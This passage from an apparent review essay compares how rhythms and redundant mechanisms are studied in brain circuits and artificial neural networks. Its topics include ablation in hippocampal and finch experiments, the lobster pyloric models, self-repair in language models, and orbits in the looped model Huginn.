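This agreement supports the model only weakly, because there were just two groups to rank. A stricter test would compare the whole spectrum. In the simulation, silencing PV+ cells leaves a faster rhythm. If the rhythm in tissue vanishes without leaving a faster one, the same cell type matters in the simulation and the hippocampus, but the mechanism probably differs.

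Amilhon's group also found that rhythmic excitation of PV+ cells controlled the pyramidal cells best at about 8 Hz. In Cardin's experiment, the same treatment at that frequency had no effect on the field potential, so PV+ cells do not seem to favour the same frequency everywhere. *Inhibition-induced theta resonance in cortical circuits* suggests that the preferred frequency depends on a property of the pyramidal cells. It reports that PV+ cells make pyramidal cells fire preferentially at theta frequency in intact animals, and that a model with the h-current, which pushes a cell's voltage back up after inhibition, reproduces the effect.

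Some theta-frequency activity in CA1 does not depend on PV+ cells. When experimenters treat a slice with drugs that imitate acetylcholine, pyramidal cells receive inhibition at theta frequency, and silencing PV+ cells does not change it. CCK+ cells are the likely source of this inhibition. "Theta in CA1" may therefore refer to more than one mechanism, even in isolated tissue.

### When sudden silencing misleads

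Suddenly silencing cells can disturb parts of the brain that do not normally depend on them. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) showed this in zebra finches, whose males sing a learned song that hardly varies. A region called Nif excites another region, HVC, which researchers believe generates the song's timing.

The team injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had become variable and unstructured, like those of a young bird. When the team permanently destroyed Nif in five other birds, the birds resumed singing two days later, and their songs were much the same as before. This recovery conflicts with what researchers would usually infer from the muscimol result, that Nif helps to produce the song.

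To find out what happened in between, the team destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. Spontaneous activity in HVC collapsed immediately and recovered over the following hours. By the second day, the song and the average pattern of HVC activity during singing were back to normal. Much of the recovery in timing happened overnight, so practice cannot easily explain it.

Otchy and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulated chain of neurons. When they removed the outside excitation, many cells could no longer reach threshold, and activity died out along the chain. They then let each cell adjust its threshold to restore its usual level of activity, and the sequence returned. In this account, HVC can produce the song without Nif but needs time to adjust to the loss of input.

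The same mismatch appeared in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 ms apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex ruined their performance, but rats with permanent damage there could still do the task when tested days later.

Muting a cell type in Bezaire's model resembles the muscimol injection more than the lesion. The model's cells cannot adjust their thresholds or synapses, so the network stays in the state it enters just after the loss. A cell type could therefore look essential in the simulation even if a living circuit would recover its theta rhythm within days of losing those cells.

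Permanent lesions can mislead in the opposite direction, because recovery may hide a real contribution. *Methods matter* describes two primate brain regions that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Destroying either one causes only a brief deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one. A researcher who removed only one might wrongly conclude it had no role in eye movements.

The effect of a sudden intervention also depends on its details. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that perturbing Nif's fibres in HVC with 200 ms of light did not disrupt song. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons, and the birds' song took 30–90 days to recover. Some of HVC's activity was still abnormal after the song returned, so a recovered behaviour doesn't guarantee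 that the circuit is producing it in the original way.

Experiments that excite cells can also be misleading. Bence Ölveczky, who led the finch work, argued in Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* that optogenetics may show that a circuit can perform a function without showing that it normally does. Similarly, PV+ cells that produce gamma under a bright light may not normally produce it.

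### Could a rhythm be a byproduct?

Even a complete account of how a rhythm arises would not show what it is for. Circuits need inhibition to keep excitation under control, and delayed inhibition can produce a rhythm whether or not other cells use its timing. A rhythm could therefore be a side effect of keeping activity stable.

Some neuroscientists suspect that many brain rhythms are only side effects of neural activity. One, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Brain Waves*, accepts that oscillations accompany changes in brain state but thinks there is much weaker evidence that they have causal effects. He points out that bats have a working hippocampus with no apparent theta. This counts against the claim that every hippocampus needs theta, though rats may still use it. Another reader recalls a scientist comparing brain waves to the noise of a football crowd, which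 tells a listener outside the stadium that someone has scored but played no part in the goal.

To test whether a rhythm has a function, experimenters need to change the rhythm and measure something it might affect. But almost any way of changing a rhythm also changes how much the cells fire.

### Interrupting and prolonging ripples

Ripples have the strongest experimental link to memory. During a ripple, groups of hippocampal cells repeat sequences in which they fired earlier, while the animal was moving, a process called replay. In a typical experiment, a computer detects the start of a ripple and immediately triggers a pulse that cuts it short. Control animals receive similar pulses outside ripples, so any difference between the groups should come from losing the ripples.

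*Differential ripple propagation along the hippocampal longitudinal axis* summarises the results in rodents. Disrupting ripples during learning, or during the sleep that follows, worsens later performance. Shortening ripples impairs working memory, and using light to prolong them improves it. *Sleep spindles mediate hippocampal-neocortical coupling during long-duration ripples* adds that disturbing only the late part of ripples harms memory. The improvement from prolonging ripples is particularly useful evidence, because an intervention that merely damaged the circuit would be unlikely to help.

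However, the effect depends on the task. In *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, Deceuninck and colleagues (2024) interrupted ripples in awake rats that repeatedly had to learn new locations. The rats remembered the locations as well as before. Awake ripples may matter for only some uses of memory, or ripples during later sleep may have made up for the loss.

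None of these experiments isolates the 150 Hz rhythm. Cutting a ripple short also stops the replay and removes thousands of spikes, while prolonging one recruits additional neurons. The results are good evidence that the whole event matters for memory, but they would be much the same if memory depended only on the replayed sequence and the fast rhythm merely reflected the inhibition that keeps the sequence in order.

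### Does gamma carry communication?

A popular theory holds that gamma helps brain areas communicate. Inhibition makes a group of cells briefly unresponsive in every cycle, so signals should have more effect if they arrive between waves of inhibition. Two areas whose gamma rhythms line up would then exchange signals more easily than two that are out of step. *Brain Gamma-Stimulation* presents this view, stating that gamma makes communication more efficient, precise and selective. The sceptical alternative is that active cortex tends to produce gamma, so gamma accompanies communication without helping it.

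The 2009 experiments support one part of the theory. Cardin's group used light to impose a 40 Hz rhythm and moved a whisker at one of five points in the cycle. The timing changed the size and precision of the pyramidal cells' response. But at three of the five points the response was smaller than without the rhythm, so the experiments mainly showed that inhibition can block signals that arrive at the wrong moment.

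Sohal and colleagues measured how much information a pyramidal cell's spikes carried about the strength of its input. When they made the input rise and fall at 40 Hz, the information in a 25 ms window increased from 0.43 to 0.62 bits. A simple simulated neuron given identical input showed no such gain, which suggests the gain depends on ion channels the simple model lacks.

In both cases the experimenters supplied the rhythm, and it was much more regular than natural gamma seems to be. *Membrane Potential Dynamics of Spontaneous and Visually Evoked Gamma Activity in V1* (Perrenoud, Pennartz and Gentet, 2016) found that strong gamma in the visual cortex of awake mice came in bouts of only one to three cycles. Two areas would have little time to line up their rhythms before a bout ended. The theory could still hold if a common input starts the bouts in both areas together, but then that input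 would provide much of the coordination.

Experiments on behaviour have not resolved the dispute. *Gamma oscillations in somatosensory cortex recruit prefrontal and descending serotonergic pathways* reports that driving PV+ cells at 40 Hz roughly doubled gamma power in awake mice and made their paws hypersensitive to touch. Control mice, which lacked the light-sensitive channel, had neither the increase in gamma nor the extra PV+ spikes, so the comparison does not show whether the rhythm or the added inhibition changed the animals' sensitivity. Suppressing gamma also leaves the cause unclear, because the intervention in *Gamma rhythms and visual information in mouse V1* lowered theta and beta power as well as gamma in the visual cortex.

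### Changing when theta occurs

Theta makes it easier to separate timing from the amount of firing, because experimenters can alter the rhythm from outside the hippocampus, through the septum. Etter and colleagues report that memory got worse when experimenters cooled the septum, and when they used light on its PV+ cells to scramble or pace theta. Hippocampal cells still fired at their usual places and times. Animals can apparently keep an accurate map of where they are while losing some of their ability to remember what happened there.

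The same review cites an experiment that varied only the timing of stimulation. Exciting hippocampal PV+ cells at the peak of theta improved memory storage, while exciting them at the trough improved retrieval. This dependence on phase is hard to explain if theta is just a sign that the hippocampus is active.

In *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay*, Joshi, Comrie and colleagues (2025) disrupted the pattern of spike timing within theta cycles. This impaired learning, but replay continued. A learning problem after a theta intervention therefore does not necessarily mean that the intervention also damaged ripples.

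These findings make it likely that the timing of activity within theta matters for memory in rodents. They do not show whether CA1 generates theta itself or follows a rhythm from the septum.

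## Different circuits that produce the same behaviour

The two full-scale models of CA1 give conflicting results on whether the region can produce theta alone, and experiments on tissue suggest that theta may have more than one mechanism. The same rhythm may have different causes in different cases, which could explain these conflicts. This can happen through degeneracy or redundancy. In degeneracy, differently built circuits produce the same behaviour, so an explanation that is right for one animal can be wrong for another. In redundancy, a single circuit contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour, so removing one may change very little.

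### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied how different circuits can produce the pyloric rhythm, which moves part of a lobster's stomach. Three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order about every 1.5 seconds. A pacemaker group fires first and inhibits two kinds of follower neuron, LP and PY. The followers then rebound from this inhibition and fire, LP before PY.

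The model had one cell for each group and seven inhibitory synapses. The team chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths between zero and 100 nanosiemens. That makes 150 combinations of cells and 135,000 combinations of synapse strengths, and the team simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

About 4 million circuits (20 per cent) fired in the right order. A stricter test compared 15 features, such as the period and the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. The 452,516 circuits (2.2 per cent) that passed were within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on all 15 features.

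The successful circuits varied widely. All 150 combinations of cells appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every tested value, from absent to 100 nanosiemens. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits and is also weak in real lobsters.

Most synapses still covered their full range when the team compared only circuits that behaved very similarly. The team made this comparison because lobsters vary, so the original test may have been too easy to pass. They picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and collected the others that matched each one to within 10 per cent on all 15 features, which gave sets of 534, 633 and 207 circuits.

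The period was more constrained than the synapses. All five pacemakers burst without input, every 1.46 to 1.64 seconds, and they largely set the period of the whole circuit. The simulations therefore show many ways to make the followers fire at the right time, but few ways to generate the rhythm itself.

In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of simulations can establish how real circuits are built. A circuit can work in simulation without existing in any lobster. Prinz and colleagues do cite some independent evidence that real circuits vary, from recordings in which the conductances of the same identified neuron differ severalfold between animals. But they did not simulate whether their circuits keep working when chemical signals change the properties of the cells, as real circuits must, and they acknowledged that this requirement might rule out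 some of the successful ones.

### Why the average of working circuits may not work

Suppose a rhythm depends on a loop in which pyramidal cells excite interneurons with strength *a*, and the interneurons inhibit the pyramidal cells with strength *b*. The loop's strength is *a* × *b*. Suppose the rhythm is normal only if this product is between 4 and 6.

| Circuit | *a* | *b* | *a* × *b* | Normal rhythm? |
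|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Animal 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Average of the two | 3 | 3 | 9 | No |

Each animal's circuit works, but a model built from their average values does not. Measuring more animals of these two kinds would make the average more precise, but the model still wouldn't work. The animals share a relationship between the two strengths, which a researcher can see only by measuring both in the same animal. Averaging the logarithms would give a working circuit here (√5 × √5 = 5), but only someone who already knew that the product mattered would have a reason to do that.

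Prinz's group cites a 2002 paper by Golowasch and colleagues in which averaging failed in a model of a single neuron. Full-scale models of CA1 could have the same problem because they combine measurements from many animals. If such a model fails to produce theta, averaging could be the cause even if every measurement is accurate.

### Several theta generators in one network

Almost any synapse is missing from some of the successful pyloric circuits. Deleting it from a circuit that has it could still stop that circuit from working, because the other synapses may have strengths that work only when it is present. Testing for redundancy therefore requires removing parts from a single circuit.

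In *An integrative model of the intrinsic hippocampal theta rhythm*, Hummos and Nair (2017) identified five possible generators of theta in a small model of CA3. The model had 63 pyramidal cells, 8 basket cells and 8 O-LM cells, with random input from 30 cells representing the entorhinal cortex. They ran each generator alone, then removed each from the full network.

| Generator | Peak frequency when run alone | Effect of removal on theta |
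|---|---|---|
| Adaptation within each pyramidal cell | 8 Hz | Minimal |
| Random entorhinal input shared between pyramidal cells | About 9 Hz | Largest fall |
| Connections between pyramidal cells | 8 Hz | Second-largest fall |
| Loop between pyramidal and O-LM cells | 6–8 Hz | Smaller fall |
| Loop between pyramidal and basket cells | No clear peak of its own until the modellers changed the connections, then 8 Hz | Slight rise |

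No single removal abolished theta. In the full-scale model of CA1, by contrast, muting one interneuron type was often enough to remove theta.

The result for entorhinal input is surprising because that input had no rhythm. Each pyramidal cell adapts after firing and is most likely to fire again about 90 ms later. On average, two pyramidal cells share 19 per cent of their entorhinal inputs, so a chance burst of input makes many cells fire together. They tend to fire together again once their adaptation has faded. Hummos and Nair tested whether this sharing mattered by giving each pyramidal cell its own random input, at a rate that kept the average firing the same.

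How much each generator mattered depended on the level of acetylcholine. When the level was low, removing the connections between pyramidal cells did more damage and removing O-LM cells did less. When it was high, the pattern reversed.

### Joint ablations

A circuit with two generators, A and B, could have two versions, one in which either generator alone is enough to produce the rhythm and one that needs both.

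| Part removed | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rhythm | Rhythm |
| A | Rhythm | No rhythm |
| B | Rhythm | No rhythm |
| A and B | No rhythm | No rhythm |

If either generator is enough to produce the rhythm, ablating one at a time won't reveal a necessary part. Similarly, destroying either of the two eye-movement regions caused only a brief deficit. Removing both generators shows that the circuit needs at least one of them, but even this result could mislead, because losing both might leave the cells with too little excitation to fire at all. Restoring A alone and then B alone is a useful check, since the rhythm should return each time.

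Hummos and Nair ran generators alone and removed them one at a time, but did not report removing pairs from the full network. Their results suggest removing the O-LM cells and adaptation in the pyramidal cells together. Three of the generators (shared input, connections between pyramidal cells, and the basket-cell loop) rely on that adaptation. If removing it barely affects theta, most of the remaining rhythm probably comes from the slow inhibition of the O-LM loop. Removing both should then abolish theta or greatly reduce it. If it doesn't, the network has another, unidentified generator.

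*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on living mice that shows how useful joint removal can be. In one motor area, neurons in both halves of the brain stay active while a mouse waits to move. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Apparently, either side could maintain the plan for the movement and restore the other's activity.

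The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. The nine cell types in the full-scale CA1 model form 36 pairs but 511 possible combinations of one or more types. At four hours per run, testing the pairs would take six days and testing the full set about twelve weeks. A language model with 1,000 attention heads would have 499,500 pairs of heads, so researchers need some theory of which parts might substitute for each other.

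Hummos and Nair argue that silencing O-LM cells in living animals left theta intact because other generators compensated, and that the result is therefore no evidence against a role for O-LM cells. This might be right, but redundancy could explain away any negative result about any proposed generator. The argument becomes testable when it predicts a condition in which silencing the generator should disrupt the rhythm. Their model makes such a prediction, that silencing O-LM cells will affect theta more when acetylcholine is high.

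### Clock and pizza networks

Artificial networks show degeneracy too. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to do addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 gives 1. Their version had 59 positions instead of 12. The networks they analysed in most detail placed the numbers around circles, with the number *a* at an angle *wa*, where *w* sets the spacing.

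In the "clock" algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two inputs *a* and *b*, which requires multiplying their coordinates. It then gives each candidate answer *c* the score

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

In the "pizza" algorithm, the network averages the two points, which requires only addition. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and its direction depends on *a* + *b*, so a network can divide the disc into slices that correspond to answers. But the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on *a* − *b*, which adds a factor to the score:

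|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

For two numbers on opposite sides of the circle, this factor is zero. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The network cannot tell these sums apart using that circle alone. It therefore uses several circles with different spacings, because numbers opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. One pizza network scored 32.8 per cent with a single circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

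Zhong's group could switch networks from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm by strengthening attention, the component that weighs different parts of the input against one another. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Both kinds of network scored 100 per cent on validation examples, so accuracy could not show which algorithm a network had learned.

Two later papers dispute how different the clock and pizza networks are. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded one of Zhong's clock networks and one of the pizza networks and examined the first layer after attention. In both networks, the inputs formed a disc there, as expected of a pizza. A clock should already have added the angles by that layer, which would put the inputs on a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. This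 is strong evidence against the original account of the clock network, though it applies only to modular addition.

The two original networks may have more in common than Zhong's group thought, but they still behave differently when damaged. With only three circles left, the clock network scored 100 per cent and the pizza network 91.4 per cent. With one circle left, the pizza network failed completely at certain values of *a* − *b*, whereas the clock network's accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*.

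### Several explanations of the same network

Even for one fixed network, the evidence may fit several explanations. This problem, called non-identifiability, is a property of the tests rather than of the circuit. It can result from redundancy or from a test that is too easy to pass.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The team tried every possible subnetwork and found 85 that computed the function perfectly with everything else removed. They also found an average of 536 consistent ways to read the units of each subnetwork as logic gates.

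Many of these explanations conflict. A network can compute exclusive or (XOR) by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It can instead check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". These two algorithms have different intermediate steps.

The first test is fairly weak because a subnetwork that can do the task alone may not be the one the intact network uses. The second approach was stricter. The team started from a candidate algorithm, matched its steps to groups of units, changed the activations of those units, and checked that the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, with 159 successful matches in total.

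Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. None of the networks in the size experiment had exactly one circuit explanation.

It is unclear how far these results apply to large language models, which handle many more tasks and inputs, but Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They also consider the view that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts behaviour or helps to control it. Such explanations may be enough for some purposes, but even if they have agreed in every test so far, they can still predict different results for a new intervention.

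### Self-repair in language models

Language models also have redundancy that appears only after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer, a later layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might encourage backups.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the effect for single attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. The researchers calculated how much a head directly added to the score of the correct next word. They then replaced the head's output with its output on other text and measured how far the score fell. If a head contributed 2 points but removing it lowered the score by only 0.8, later parts of the model must have made up the other 1.2. Many heads in later layers showed this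 self-repair, though it was usually incomplete and varied from one input to another.

When a component of a language model fails during the test, the weights stay fixed, and later components compensate immediately because their input has changed. The finches' song, by contrast, took hours or days to recover after a lesion, as the surviving circuit changed. The language model's backup also differs from two generators that both run all the time, since it may do little until the first component fails.

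Researchers can measure the compensation by ablating a head twice. The first ablation leaves later components free to respond and measures how much the behaviour depends on the head. The second fixes their activations at their original values and measures what the head was contributing directly. A modeller could do much the same in a simulated hippocampus by muting one cell type while replaying the recorded spikes of the others.

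### Do explanations survive another run?

Researchers can test whether a circuit's details are accidents by repeating either the training or the analysis and checking whether the details change. Retraining the network tests for degeneracy, in which different circuits produce the same behaviour. Analysing the same network again tests whether the method gives a consistent answer.

Researchers less often test a circuit by retraining the model. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that researchers who find a circuit in one model typically do not know whether it exists in a copy trained from a different random start. It cites a study in which the attention heads most important for distinguishing the senses of a word were in different layers of different copies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends branching a training run into many copies to separate properties of the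 training setup from accidents of one run.

Repeated analyses of the same network may only partly agree. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tests sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many "features" that people can try to interpret. Two autoencoders trained on the same activity shared many features, but some appeared in only one, and longer training did not eliminate the differences. These unstable features could still have plausible interpretations, so plausibility is a poor guide to whether a feature will reappear.

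*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that repeated searches of an image model also found different circuits, partly because they selected different components with similar functions. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), circuits found with two different samples of data shared about 58 per cent of their connections for one behaviour and 77 per cent for another. Yet when the researchers used those circuits to derive directions in activity space for changing the model's behaviour, the directions were nearly the same (similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, where 1 is identical). The method averages over many features, which hides differences between individual connections.

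A more consistent method is not necessarily more accurate. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a procedure whose circuits overlapped by 97 per cent on average across 40 runs. The procedure removes much of the randomness in the search, but a method with a strong bias could find the same wrong circuit every time. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) treats agreement between runs as suggestive evidence, less important than faithfulness to the network's actual mechanism.

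### When a shared description is enough

One reply is that researchers have been looking for uniqueness at the wrong level. Two programs can sort a list with the same algorithm even though their machine code differs, and circuits with different parts might also share an algorithm.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, make this case for the clock and pizza networks. The algorithm they describe resembles a method for finding a number from its remainders. A number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. One that leaves 10 when divided by 13 could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. In the networks, each spacing of the circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and combining several spacings leaves one.

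This description is informative because it could have been wrong. It predicts that the number of spacings grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions, which McCracken and colleagues confirmed across a wide range of sizes. The prediction does not hold for networks with one hidden layer and no learned placement of the numbers, which use about half as many spacings as there are positions. The statement "the network adds correctly" is true of every successful network, but it does not explain how any of them adds.

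The reply works when the shared description also predicts the effects of the interventions that matter. The shared description can predict how many spacings a new network will use, but not which sums will fail after someone removes all but one circle, because that differs between the clock and pizza networks. Moving up a level also helps little with exclusive or, because the two explanations that passed the strict test were already different algorithms.

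Theta in the CA3 model is similar, because adaptation and O-LM inhibition can each hold pyramidal cells back for roughly a tenth of a second. The description "a slow process delays the next burst" fits both, and it correctly suggests that a faster process should give a faster rhythm. When Hummos and Nair cut the time constant of adaptation from 100 to 25 ms in unconnected pyramidal cells, the peak frequency rose from 8 to 17 Hz. But an experimenter who wants to stop theta in an animal needs to know which process is delaying the bursts, and in this model that depends on the level of acetylcholine.

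## Unplanned oscillations in artificial neural networks

A rhythm in a simulated brain counts as emergent only if nobody adjusted the model until it appeared. Training adjusts an artificial network many thousands of times, but usually to improve its answers rather than to produce a rhythm. An oscillation that the task does not require is therefore unplanned in much the same sense as theta in a simulated hippocampus. Researchers have found such oscillations in small networks trained on memory tasks, in language models that apply the same layers repeatedly, and in the weights of networks during training. Those in language models are the least well explained.

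### How to find a fixed point or a limit cycle

In a recurrent network, the units feed their activity back to one another, so the network's state can keep changing after its input ends. A typical equation is

τ dx/dt = −x + J tanh(x) + input

where x lists the activations of all the units, J holds the connection strengths, and the function tanh keeps each unit's output between −1 and 1.

In 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak published a method for analysing trained networks of this kind. It first looks for fixed points, states at which dx/dt is zero, by taking many states that the network visits and adjusting each one to minimise its speed of change. Near each point it finds, a linear approximation shows whether a small disturbance would shrink, grow or rotate. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* describes one of their examples, a network trained to produce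 sine waves at a frequency set by its input. The input moved the network's operating point along a band of slowly changing states, and the position on that band determined the frequency.

The network's state keeps changing on a limit cycle, so finding one takes an extra step. The researcher records the state once per cycle. On a limit cycle these snapshots are all the same, so the cycle is a fixed point of the Poincaré map, the rule that takes each snapshot to the next. The map also gives multipliers, which measure how much of a small disturbance remains after each cycle. With a multiplier of 0.5, an eighth remains after three cycles. If any multiplier is larger than 1, the disturbance grows and the cycle is unstable.

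### Memories stored in the phase of an oscillation

*Trained recurrent neural networks develop phase-locked limit cycles* (Pals, Macke and Barak, 2024) applied these tools to networks of 512 units. Each network received a reference oscillation, taken from field potentials in rat CA1, and a brief pulse that meant either *a* or *b*. It then had to produce its own oscillation for the rest of the 0.8-second trial. This oscillation had to be roughly in step with the reference after *a*, and shifted half a cycle from that phase after *b*.

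After training, the team replaced the rat recordings with a pure sine wave and calculated the Poincaré map. From many starting states, the network settled into one of two stable limit cycles, one for each memory. A strong enough *a* pulse made the *b* cycle unstable and forced the network onto the *a* cycle, where it stayed after the pulse ended.

The team then reduced the network to two phases:

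dθ/dt = ω

dφ/dt = ω + g(φ, θ)

θ is the phase of the reference, φ is the phase of the network's own oscillation, and ω is their shared frequency. The function g gives how much the reference speeds up or slows down the network's oscillation at each combination of phases. Pals and colleagues calculated g from the trained weights, and the two equations then had two stable solutions close to those of the full network.

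A simpler function shows why there can be two memories. If g = −k sin 2(φ − θ), with k positive, the gap between the phases settles at either zero or half a cycle and returns there after a small push. If a pulse adds the term −s sin(φ − θ), the half-cycle gap becomes unstable once s exceeds 2k, leaving only one memory.

Explaining how the connections produce these phases was harder. The team fitted a distribution to the trained weights, but networks with weights drawn from it did not work reliably. They then designed a distribution by hand, with one group of units to generate the oscillation and two to couple it to the reference. Ten networks built this way behaved like the original, so the design is sufficient for the task. But the failed fit suggests that the design leaves out something about how the trained weights are arranged.

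The stability analysis also predicted how the network would behave well outside the training range. The network should keep both memories with a low-frequency reference only if the reference is also weak. At some other settings, the network's own oscillation should run at two or four times the reference frequency and still have two stable phases. Simulations at sample settings showed these behaviours. Pals and colleagues suggest looking for the same dependence in the brain, where the frequency and amplitude of theta vary naturally.

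This oscillation was partly planned, because the task included one rhythm as input and required another as output. But the internal oscillator was not strictly necessary, because some trained networks solved the task with a rate code. In those networks, some units passed on the reference, others inverted it, and the pulse determined which group controlled the output.

### Limit cycles in tasks without a rhythm

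Other tasks give clearer examples. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025), networks had to delay their response, and some developed limit cycles although nothing in the task was periodic. Others used a band of slowly changing states instead. Which mechanism developed depended on the task and on the learning rate, the size of the steps taken in training. *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly* reports that networks solved the same memory task with fixed points, limit cycles or both, depending on the training setup.

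A limit cycle could be useful in a delay task because the network's state takes a predictable time to travel part of the way round it. If the trial ends before the state returns to its starting point, training does not penalize the state for going round again. The repetition would then be a side effect of a mechanism that only needs to work once. Running the network for longer than a training trial and checking whether it responds again would test this.

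Finding a limit cycle does not reveal what it does. In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023), some networks added numbers by shifting the phase of a limit cycle. A given number shifted the phase by nearly the same amount no matter when it arrived, and the sum of the measured shifts predicted the phase at the end of a trial. This is good evidence that the phase carries the running total. In *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020), by contrast, the network held its memory only while approaching the limit cycle and lost it on arrival. As training improved the network's accuracy, the approach took longer.

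The networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) went round a closed loop when they received random input but settled to a single fixed point without it, so the loop was not a limit cycle. This resembles the noise-driven resonance in models of gamma oscillations, except that the loop's radius grew in proportion to the variance of the input. In a linear resonance, it would grow in proportion to the square root of the variance.

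### Orbits in looped language models

Most language models pass each token (a word or part of a word) through a fixed stack of layers once. A looped model applies some of its layers repeatedly before predicting the next token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers convert the text into an internal form e, a block of four layers runs in a loop, and two more layers turn the result into a prediction. The loop follows the rule

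s_i = R(e, s_{i−1})

where s_i is the internal state after i passes and R is the block. The first state is random. The number of passes varied during training, with an average of 32.

The team ran the loop for up to 128 passes and plotted the states along their main directions of variation. For many tokens the state converged to a fixed point. For others, including the "3" in a question that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelette", it circled. A few states drifted steadily in one direction. The training objective did not specify these patterns. The same orbits appeared from different random starting states, so they depend on the text and the weights.

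Geiping and colleagues suggest that orbits might help with arithmetic, as circular patterns do in some networks trained to add, and might also have wider uses in reasoning. They did not test either idea by changing an orbit and measuring the effect on the model's answers.

An orbit counts as unplanned only if it runs from one complete pass through the block to the next. The block's four layers do different things, so a measurement taken after every layer is likely to repeat every four layers because of the architecture. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports large periodic swings of this kind in how highly Huginn's intermediate states ranked the final answer, and the results depended on the layer and the decoding method. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) traces another repeating pattern in Huginn to the measuring tool.

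Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, counted such orbits across a test set of school mathematics questions. The frequency depended heavily on the text placed before each question:

| Text before the question | Tokens with an orbit | Questions with at least one orbit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.53% |
| Short instruction about mathematics | 0.00% | 0.38% |
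| Long description of a persona | 0.13% | 2.50% |
| Padding as long as the persona text | 0.02% | 0.23% |

Geiping's group used the persona text for their plots, which made orbits look more common than they usually are. Padding of the same length had much less effect, so the text's content matters as well as its length.

These percentages depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues acknowledge choosing by eye. They labelled a token as having reached a fixed point if at least 90 per cent of its states had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with the final one. That allows an angle of up to 18 degrees, so a small orbit would count as a fixed point. The finding that large orbits are rare is more reliable than the exact percentages.

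On the question with the largest orbit, most measures of how the model spread its attention over the text barely changed from pass to pass. This suggests that orbits do not reorganise the computation, but the group did not remove the orbit or check whether it changed the prediction.

They found that some untrained looped models, with random weights and 16 layers in the loop, also oscillated instead of settling, which makes it less likely that every orbit has a function. Training may still put an orbit to use, but an orbit alone is not evidence that the model has learned anything.

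*Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (2026) describes one way for orbits to begin. In some looped networks, a pair of multipliers at the fixed point reaches magnitude 1 as a parameter changes, and the state starts to circle. This is the discrete-time equivalent of a Hopf bifurcation. In other networks, the fixed point merges with an unstable one and disappears. Calculating the multipliers for Huginn's orbiting tokens would test whether their orbits begin with the Hopf-type bifurcation.

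### Do the oscillations affect the answer?

Average performance reveals little about Huginn's orbits because they are so rare. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) reports that halving the number of passes increased Huginn's average prediction error by only 0.0018 nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. The later passes could still matter for tokens that orbit. Suppose that 0.13 per cent of tokens orbit, and that halving the passes cuts the probability of the correct token in each case to 37 per cent of its former value, a loss of one nat. This would raise the average error by only 0.0013 nats.

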